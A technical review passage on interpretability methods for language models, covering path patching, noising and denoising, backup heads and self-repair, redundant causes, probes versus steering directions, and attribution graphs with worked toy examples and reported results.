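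Many methods patch a single connection, or edge, and then let the rest of the network respond, so the measured effect combines several routes. In the earlier example with three components, B = 1.5 × (1 − A), C = A + 0.4B and y = 2A + B + C, and the original run had A = 1 and y = 3. If we switch A off only in the input to B, B rises to 1.5 and passes this value to both C and the output, so y becomes 2 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 5.1. The edge from A to B therefore has an effect of +2.1, with +1.5 from the route through B alone and +0.6 from the route through B and then C.

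Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, separate such routes by calculating how a change passes along a single chain. For a path through components a, b and c, with x for a component's input in the original run and f for the function it computes, removing the path gives:

Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Each component receives only the change from the component before it, and the final logits receive only Δc. If the experiment patches in an altered prompt instead of removing the path, the first line becomes the difference between a's outputs on the two prompts.

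The number of paths grows exponentially with network depth, so the method starts at the logits and works backwards, extending only paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. It can miss a long path if the last part has a small effect. On a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, the search found 97.5% of the components in the known circuit, but only 47.6% of the connections. In a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, the version with altered prompts scored 2.24 on GPT-2, close to the best score of 2.30. On the larger Qwen-2.5 it scored only 0.35, compared with 0.28 for random selection and 1.63 for the best method. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search covered too few of the larger model's paths.

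### Noising and denoising

The experiments so far have all used noising, which puts an activation from the altered prompt into the original run. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into the altered run. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show this with a tiny transformer. It has one layer with two heads, A₁ and A₂, which feed a component whose output is y. Each head normally outputs 1, and outputs 0 when ablated. With x for the sum of the two heads and ReLU for the function that turns negative numbers into 0, they set up three gates:

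- AND: y = ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: y = ReLU(x), with A₂ normally outputting 1.5 instead of 1

| Heads switched on | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A₁ only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A₂ only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the first row, where both heads are on, and switches one off. In the OR gate this has no effect, because the other head is enough. In the AND gate it turns the output off. Denoising starts in the last row, where both heads are off, and switches one on. This turns the OR gate on but leaves the AND gate off. In the ADDER gate, both noising and denoising change the output.

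Noising therefore tests whether the head's original activation is necessary when everything else comes from the original prompt, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else comes from the altered prompt. A head can pass one test and fail the other, so a paper that reports only one leaves either necessity or sufficiency untested.

Using both still misses some causes. Suppose that X = 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, that A = X, and that a backup B switches on when the task calls for it but A is off:

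B = X AND (NOT A)

y = A OR B

| Experiment | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise A and B together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising detects A, but patching in either direction misses B, because B is off on both prompts and patching it replaces 0 with 0. An experimenter can detect B only by removing A first or by setting B to a nonzero value.

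### The gate study in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues used these gates to analyse methods for finding circuits. They judge a circuit faithful if the network still gives its normal output when every connection outside the circuit carries altered activations, and complete if removing the circuit destroys the behaviour.

They prove two corollaries. The first generalizes the table above: noising can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. The second describes the smallest circuit that meets each standard:

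| Standard | AND gates | OR gates | ADDER gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | All connections | One connection per gate | All connections |
| Completeness | One connection per gate | All connections | All connections |

One working input gives an OR gate its full effect, so adding the second does not make the circuit more faithful. But if the circuit contains only one input, removing the circuit leaves the other in the network, and the gate still works. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore leave out redundant connections.

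Noising methods find different amounts of an OR gate depending on how they search. ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves out any whose removal makes little difference. Removing one input to the gate changes nothing, so ACDC leaves it out. The other input is then necessary, so ACDC keeps it. Which input it keeps depends on the search order. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others remain in place, so it finds neither input. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep and usually keeps one of the two inputs.

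To recover all three types, Chen and colleagues ran each method with both noising and denoising. They classified connections that only noising found as AND, connections that only denoising found as OR, and connections that both found as ADDER. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, which were identifying the recipient in a sentence, completing a year with a later one, and matching a pronoun to its noun. Circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 connections.

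For circuits with the same number of connections, removing those found by the combined method damaged performance noticeably more than removing those found by noising alone. This is the study's best evidence for hidden redundancy, because connections that noising had missed mattered once the others were gone. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful, as the second corollary predicts.

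Chen and colleagues also ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of circuits. The table shows how many more differed with noising alone than with the combined method, on the recipient task:

| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

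They attribute the extra variation to noising methods choosing an arbitrary input from each OR gate. Another possible explanation for EdgePruning is that its combined version averages the results of two separate searches, which would reduce random variation even in a network without OR gates.

The classification also depends on cutoffs. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some weak ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues limit this error by giving both circuits the same number of connections. Even so, ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, so these proportions reflect the search method at least as much as the network.

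The labels fit what researchers already knew about the recipient task. Inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions, such as one that detects repeated words and one that tracks the previous word, while inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function. But the claim that any circuit breaks down into these three gates is too strong, because none of them can express NOT, so they can't represent a head that keeps its backup switched off.

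### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, the recipient task above. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads that perform seven functions between them. Three "name mover" heads write the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated these three, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over their role.

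Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this effect again. Their outcome is the margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name:

| Run | Margin |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.57 |
| Three name movers removed | 2.29 |
| Name movers removed, eight backup heads frozen at their original outputs | about 1.72 |

Removing the name movers has a total effect of only −0.28. With the eight backups frozen, the effect is about −0.85. This is the natural direct effect with the backups as mediators, and it still includes paths through all the other components. The backups' response therefore recovers 0.57 of the 0.85 lost, or about two thirds. Someone who saw only the total effect would underestimate what the name movers do in the intact model by a factor of three.

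The backups contributed 0.57 directly to the margin before the name movers were removed (the match with the 0.57 above is a coincidence) and 1.68 afterwards. So they were not fully dormant before the removal, and they fit the earlier model of a backup only approximately. Their direct contribution rose by 1.11, almost twice the drop in the margin from freezing them, possibly because other components compensate for the frozen backups as well.

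McGrath and colleagues (2023) found compensation between whole layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), late MLP layers in this model lower the logit of the leading token. If an earlier layer stops promoting that token, these layers can lower its logit less, which makes up for part of the loss. An attention head in GPT-2 small does something similar, called copy suppression. It lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, so weakening the prediction also weakens the suppression.

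Some self-repair occurs even when no other component changes its output. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it. If removing a head shrinks the stream from a size of 10 to 8, rescaling makes the remaining contributions to the correct token 25% larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling and part to small sets of neurons that no longer counteract the removed head. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

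When Gong and colleagues repeated the name mover ablations with the scale fixed at its original value, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much, so rescaling is not the main explanation for the result.

### Searching for backups

Ablating a fully dormant backup has no effect in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues search for backups after removing a known set of components. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the known set present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the backup circuit above, ablating B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is gone. Ablating a head with no role in the task has an effect of 0 both times.

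On the recipient task, this method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads caused similar damage but gave only 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

The method's top eight heads were also better at maintaining the behaviour than the documented backups. Freezing them after removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 on average for random heads, so the documented list is probably incomplete.

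The evidence for other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested 12 sets of components and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. Their ranking of the heads agreed with this measurement more often than not in 11 of the 12 sets, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads their method chose completed a circuit better than random heads did, but in three of those models the next most active heads of the same type did at least as well.

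### Standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backup components switch on when another component fails. They argue that the components that appear to compensate already respond to the upstream signal in the intact model, and that ablation only changes the amount of signal.

In their task, models judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in only one fact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53–57% of the total effect on the answer. They set the core's signal to several points on a scale λ instead of deleting it. On this scale, λ = 1 is the activation on the original statement, λ = −1 is the activation on its partner, and λ = 0 is halfway between.

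At each point they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct answer. A backup that waits for a failure should stay at its resting value until the signal falls below some level, and only then respond. A component that always responds to the signal should instead follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope. Suppose own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the intact model, so it opposes the correct answer. An ablation that sets the core to the midpoint (λ = 0) would raise the component's contribution to 0.5. This gain of 1.5 could make the component look like a backup that had just switched on.

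Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because their contributions fall as the core's signal grows, and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. Across the four models, the lines explained 65–91% of the variation at these new points. In GPT-2 small's recipient circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven had negative slopes.

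An ordinary ablation can be extreme on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.5 on a true statement and 2.5 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, half a unit from each. Zero is three units from the midpoint, so zeroing the neuron corresponds to λ = −6, six times as far from the midpoint as the partner statement. If one researcher sets a neuron to zero and another sets the same neuron to an average, they may report different amounts of self-repair because they removed different amounts of signal.

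A straight line is good evidence against a sharp switch, but it doesn't show whether a component is a backup. The backup in the earlier example, B = 1.5 × (1 − A), also follows a straight line, and it contributes nothing when A is fully on. The slope shows only how a component responds, so its contribution in the original run is needed to tell whether it was helping, opposing or idle. The study also covers only one task at one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. The responses levelled off beyond λ = −1, so the line does not hold for more extreme ablations.

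A path-patching experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that attention heads respond to ablation through more than one mechanism. In Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, certain "retrieval" heads have backups. Ablating the retrieval heads increased the backups' average direct contribution to the output, but cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backups did not. The backups must therefore have responded to changes that the ablation caused in other components. The model's copy-suppression heads, however, did respond when their direct input was cut. Patching only direct connections would therefore reveal the copy-suppression heads' response but miss the backups' response.

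### Mueller's argument about redundant causes

Mueller argues that methods that test one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. His main example is saturation, where a component's response levels off. Suppose either of two neurons alone would raise a later feature to 0.95, and the two together raise it to 0.99. Removing one lowers the feature by only 0.04, while removing both would eliminate it. A search that discards neurons whose individual effects are below 0.05 would therefore discard both.

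The neurons need not do the same job on all inputs. One might detect words about geography while the other detects words about politics, and both might help a model predict the name of a country. On a narrow set of questions where both are active, each makes the other look unnecessary. Testing them on more varied text could separate them, which is one reason Mueller recommends diverse data. He also recommends combining ablation with its reverse, injecting a high activation into an inactive component. Unlike denoising from the other prompt, this could reveal the dormant backup in the truth table above.

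Mueller thinks backups are easier to find than simultaneous causes, because ablation finds the main component and researchers can then remove it and search again. This works only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup the first ablation would have no effect. GPT-2's name movers still have a total effect of −0.28 despite their backups. When no member of a redundant group is known, researchers have to search over sets of components. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

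Mueller's case study of succession features in Pythia 70M concerns broken chains of dependence, another reason experiments can miss causes. The original circuit used two mechanisms to continue a numbered list. One copied a pattern from earlier in the text, and the other promoted the next item in a sequence. Besides the number detectors described earlier, Mueller found a chain that ran from features active on every comma, to features active on commas in lists of numbers, to the second mechanism.

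*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that path patching doesn't remove either problem, because it still replaces the activation of one component or connection at a time. The paper's alternative splits an MLP's response to two inputs into its response to each input alone, plus a compensation term for the remainder. In the toy OR gate, each head alone gives an output of 1 and the two together also give 1, so the compensation term is −1. This method identifies both heads as causes, but the paths it extracts leave out the compensation term, which is the part that shows the heads are redundant.

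Testing one component at a time keeps the search manageable but can miss some components. Mueller argues that the missing components may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single-component searches will consistently overlook those kinds.

### How common is simultaneous redundancy?

Mueller concedes that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though researchers had shown it was possible and had found backups in language models. He adds that when several components promote the same output, their contributions usually add up. Each then has a measurable effect, so ablating them one at a time will find them all.

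The gate study is the closest evidence since then. Removing a single connection from a supposed OR gate in GPT-2 small had little effect on the output, as simultaneous redundancy predicts. A backup is an unlikely explanation, because cutting the connection from one head to a receiver does not change what that head sends to other heads. A second head therefore has no lost signal to respond to, so if the receiver still works, the second head's ordinary output must have been enough.

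But this result follows partly from the method, which labels a connection OR only if noising did not select it. The greater damage from removing whole circuits is more informative, though it doesn't show which connections were redundant with one another. GPT-2 small is also very small by current standards, and it is still an open question whether simultaneous overdetermination is common in large language models.

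Comparing single ablations with joint ones is a simple way to check whether effects add up. In the three toy gates, the loss of output is:

| Gate | Remove A₁ | Remove A₂ | Sum of the two | Remove both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When ablating components together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, this suggests redundancy. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A joint effect smaller than the sum suggests that the components depend on one another or lie on the same route. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports this pattern for the ten components that contributed most to overconfident answers in a Qwen and a Llama model. Ablating them together had a much larger effect than ablating any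 one of them, but the effect was well below the sum. Single ablations still detect components like these.

The reply that most contributions are additive is therefore better supported for large effects than for small ones. In the gate study, ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the other two types, and every method could find them in either direction. But a behaviour can depend on many units that each have a negligible effect. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports such a case in a language model with a specially designed MLP. Ablating one unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). Ablating a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of the single ablations. The paper recommends removing the feature from all the units at once by removing the direction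 they share in activation space.

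## Probes, steering directions and attribution graphs

The direction in that last example is a pattern across many units, and researchers can use such a pattern in two ways. To read a concept, they can use a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the results to get a score. The probe gives evidence of association. To change the model's behaviour, they can use steering, an intervention that adds the direction to the activations during a run.

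### What a probe shows

To train a probe, a researcher saves a model's activations on texts with and without a concept, then fits a direction that separates the two groups. If the direction also separates activations from new texts, the activations carry information about the concept, but this does not show that any later component uses that information.

For example, let C = 1 when a prompt is dangerous. Two neurons record this, but the logit for refusing depends on only one of them:

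h₁ = C

h₂ = C

y = 3h₁

A probe on either neuron predicts refusal perfectly. Adding 1 to h₁ raises y by 3, while adding 1 to h₂ leaves y unchanged. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that readable variables may be "epiphenomenal", meaning present in the activations but not causally connected to the output, as h₂ is here. It recommends combining a probe with steering, which is a stricter test than either alone.

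Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, review other problems with probes. High accuracy may reflect what the probe itself can learn, and activations may encode properties unrelated to the model's current task. They credit Elazar and colleagues (2021) with showing that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters for the model's behaviour.

Steering measures the total effect of pushing activations along a direction. It shows that the direction can change the output, but not that it does so in ordinary runs. A large push may even produce activations that never occur on real text. To find out whether the model normally relies on the direction, a researcher would have to remove it from runs where it is active. A failed attempt to steer is also ambiguous, because a backup mechanism may have compensated or the researcher may have pushed at the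 wrong position.

### Why a good probe may steer badly

Suppose that something irrelevant, such as the length of the prompt, affects both neurons. Call it N, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let it be independent of C:

h₁ = C + N

h₂ = N

y = 3h₁

The best probe subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's, because h₁ − h₂ equals C exactly. But the average activations on dangerous and harmless prompts differ only in h₁, so the mean difference, a common choice of steering direction, points along h₁ alone.

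Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare a whole range of directions between these two. With Δμ for the mean difference and Σ for the covariance of the activations within each group, each direction has the form:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

When λ is small, this is close to the direction that best separates the groups. As λ grows, it approaches the mean difference. In the example, it is proportional to (1 + λ, −1):

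| λ | Direction, scaled to length 1 | Gap between the groups, divided by the spread within each | Effect on y of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (0.71, −0.71) | Very large | 2.1 |
| 1 | (0.89, −0.45) | 2 | 2.7 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

The best probe is the worst of the three for steering, because part of the push changes h₂, which has no effect on y. But this depends on what later layers compute. If they computed y = 3(h₁ − h₂) to cancel N, the probe direction would raise y by 4.2 and the mean difference would raise it by only 3. The probe's training data are the same in both cases, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

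Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering usually changes the output more, so they compared directions at strengths that altered the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. When they repeated the test at ten depths, this held in 59 of 60 cases.

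The best direction for steering was less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27–56% more effect than the mean difference, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. Equal disturbance on unrelated text also does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task itself.

They also transferred directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. The transferred mean difference kept less of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by their preset criteria. Two models may therefore be more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

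### Detecting and correcting hallucinations

Studies of hallucination, where a model makes up facts, found a wider gap between detection and control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated fake from real cases with an AUC of 1.000, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The direction that worked for steering, by making the model refuse, had an AUC of only about 0.7 as a probe. For output format, however, a single direction both detected the format and controlled it.

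The same paper measured the cosine similarity between the detecting and steering directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found even lower similarities, from 0.01 to 0.09, for probes that detected which values a text emphasized.

These similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because many different directions can detect the same concept. In the first example, where h₁ = C and h₂ = C, a probe that used h₂ would be perpendicular to the steering direction h₁, even though h₁ detects C equally well. Using the steering direction itself as a probe, as the hallucination study did, is more informative. According to that study, the cosine also does not predict how easily a behaviour can be steered.

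*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along probe directions that detected hallucinations had a 0% success rate across several model architectures and sizes. It suggests that these directions correlate with the process by which a model commits to an answer but are not its mechanism. The result supports this only for the outcome measured, because a direction that cannot supply a missing fact might still affect whether the model answers at all.

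Sadeghi and Becker found something close to this with trivia questions. They steered models towards "unknown" and grouped the wrong answers by how often the model repeated them when asked again. Abstentions rose by 18–44 percentage points where the wrong answers varied, but only by 2–5 points where the model mostly repeated the same one. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even for questions the model had answered correctly in another sample.

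### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The same push can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. Shafran and Geva explain the difference by splitting the effect into three factors. Their outcome is the total probability of the tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push v, this probability changes by approximately:

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

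J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes per unit change in each activation, so Jv lists the resulting changes in the logits. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. The factors are:

- Capacity, σ(Jv): how much the push changes the output in any way. A push that raised every logit equally would have no capacity, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.
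- Responsiveness, σ(r): how easily the concept's probability can move on this prompt. If the concept has total probability P, this equals √(P(1 − P)), which is largest when P is one half.
- Alignment, Corr(r, Jv): whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. It can be negative.

The formula comes from the softmax function. If the logits change by Δz, the probability of token i changes by about pᵢ × (Δzᵢ − the probability-weighted average change). Summing this over the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Δz, which equals the product of their standard deviations and their correlation.

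With a vocabulary of only two tokens, one of which expresses the concept, the numbers are easy to check:

| Probability of the concept token | Push | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | First-order change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Concept logit +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | Concept logit +1 | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | Other logit +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | Both logits +1 | 0 | 0.5 | Undefined | 0 |

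A unit push on the concept token's logit has about 25 times less effect when the token's probability starts at 1% than when it starts at 50%. In a two-token vocabulary, capacity and responsiveness are the same number, so both fall. In a real vocabulary they can differ, since a push may greatly change the balance among other tokens while the concept stays improbable.

The formula is exact only for very small pushes. A full unit push raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, an increase of 0.231, and from 0.01 to 0.027, an increase of 0.017. The size of the effect also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. The same push would raise the concept token's logit by 1 in both cases.

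### Results for 50 concepts

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations, in versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they had GPT-4.1-mini write some completions that expressed it and some neutral ones. They counted tokens that occurred only in the first group as expressing the concept, then found directions with both linear probes and the mean difference.

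Each factor varied widely. A model's capacity at any point was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Mean-difference directions had 90.4% more capacity than random ones, and probe directions had 37.6% more. In the responsiveness experiments, about 94.5% of the probability that a push added went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%, as long as the text stayed fluent. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit came mainly from the prompt.

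Alignment depended on context too. When Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for a concept on one text and used it on another, it kept at most 40% of its alignment, and less than 10% in early layers. They illustrate this with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". A "green" direction had an alignment of 0.14 when added at the final position, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding it at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much first-order effect on the answer, although the final position had more capacity.

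For the main experiment, they took 16,000 passages of web text and added a concept's mean-difference direction at one of the last eight positions. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Relative to cases where all the factors were high:

| Factor that was low | Change in the concept's probability |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 84% smaller |
| Responsiveness | 95% smaller |
| Alignment | Could reverse, suppressing the concept |
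| All three | Practically zero |

Some of this follows from arithmetic, since any product shrinks when one factor does. The experiment also shows that the formula still works for pushes of a realistic size, and that low values are common enough in ordinary text to matter. However, it compares passages that happened to differ, and they may also have differed in other ways.

To improve probes, Shafran and Geva trained them to use only the 128 directions with the most capacity for each concept and layer. These "causal probes" steered better than ordinary ones. Their scores, which combined how strongly the text expressed the concept with how fluent it was, were higher by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, which means that much of what made ordinary probes poor at steering was unnecessary for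 detection. But causal probes often steered no better than the mean difference, which is simpler to compute.

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026) connects reading and influence more directly. It averages the Jacobian over many texts, uses the average to project an activation forward to the final layer, and lists the words the result favours. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that process images. They also changed the concepts it had found, which redirected the models' answers to multi-step reasoning questions. This intervention matters because an average Jacobian describes a typical effect, and Shafran and Geva's results show how much a direction's effect can vary between contexts.

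### Attribution graphs

Steering measures the total effect of a direction but doesn't show the steps inside the model that produce it. Attribution graphs are an attempt to map those steps for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced these graphs and applied them to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Individual neurons make poor units for such a map because each tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. The transcoder has up to 30 million features, of which at most a few hundred are typically active on any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

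Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a local version with two further changes:

- They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants.
- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each position, and the factors that rescale the stream. Both keep their values from the original run.

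The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The added constants guarantee this match, so it does not show that the two models work the same way.

Fixing these quantities makes the connections between features linear. If a source feature s has activation a and a connection of weight w to a target t, the edge between them in the graph is:

A(s → t) = a × w

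The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. If we removed feature s and held all other features at their original values, the input to feature t would fall by a × w, the value of the edge from s to t. An edge therefore measures a natural direct effect in the local replacement model, with the other features as mediators. This effect can still pass through attention heads, because heads are not nodes in the graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the output logits.

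For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main routes to "basketball". One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan to features related to basketball, which also lower the logit for "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either route greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had less effect on the other route, which supports the idea that the routes are parallel.

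### The influence score

A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers need a way to decide which parts to display. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a score called influence, as follows:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value. (They mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative.)
2. Divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
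3. Multiply the weights along each path, and add up the paths of every length.

A² contains the paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on, so the result is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A node's influence on the output is the average of its entries in the rows of B for the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence.

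The first two steps remove information that a reader might expect the score to contain. Suppose an input x activates two features that then cancel out:

f = x

g = x

y = f − g

Changing x from 0 to 1 leaves y at 0, so x has no total effect. The edges on a run with x = 1 are +1 from x to each feature, +1 from f to y and −1 from g to y. With absolute values and normalization, the edges from f and g to y both become 0.5. The influence of x on y is then:

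(1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = 1

This is the largest possible value. Setting the negative edge to zero does not help, because f would then supply all the normalized input to y, and x would again have an influence of 1. In fact, x has the same influence on y in each of these networks:

| Equation for y | Total effect of changing x from 0 to 1 | Influence of x on y |
|---|---|---|
| y = f + g | +2 | 1 |
| y = f − g | 0 | 1 |
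| y = −f − g | −2 | 1 |
| y = 0.01f + 0.01g | +0.02 | 1 |

Influence measures the share of a node's input that traces back to a source, but not the direction or size of the source's effect. It is reasonable to use when deciding what a graph should display. In the cancelling network, x is a contributing cause but not a total cause, and a graph that left it out would hide how the output came to be 0. But a high influence does not imply that removing x would change the output.

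*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues for keeping the signs. Signed contributions along different paths add, so the sum for x would correctly be 1 − 1 = 0. But the paper also notes that ablation is not linear, because it changes what the remaining components compute. Even a signed sum can therefore fail to predict the effect of an ablation.

Other papers use "influence" differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines it as a signed contribution to the target logit, although it cites Ameisen and colleagues' procedure. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares a model's graphs before and after an edit to one fact, keeps the normalized score but starts from a single logit instead of averaging over several. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an older kind of feature graph in which a node's weight is its total effect,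 measured by setting the feature to zero. In the cancelling network, x would have a weight of 0 in the older kind of graph and an influence of 1 in the newer kind.

### What the graphs leave out

The cancelling network has high influence without a total effect. The reverse is also possible, because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. Suppose that x determines how much attention q a head pays to an earlier token, and that the head copies a value v from there:

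q = x

y = q × v

When x = 1 and v = 1, removing x would lower y from 1 to 0. But the graph holds q fixed at 1, so it has an edge from v to y and none from x to y.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the attribution graph traces the output to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

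The graphs also show only active features, so they omit dormant backups and can miss suppression. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those "can't answer" features are inactive, but a standard graph doesn't include them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

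Some paths in an attribution graph start at the transcoder's errors, which have no inputs there. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to input tokens through features, and the rest came from errors. In the graph for a disguised malware request, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph could not show what led Claude to refuse.

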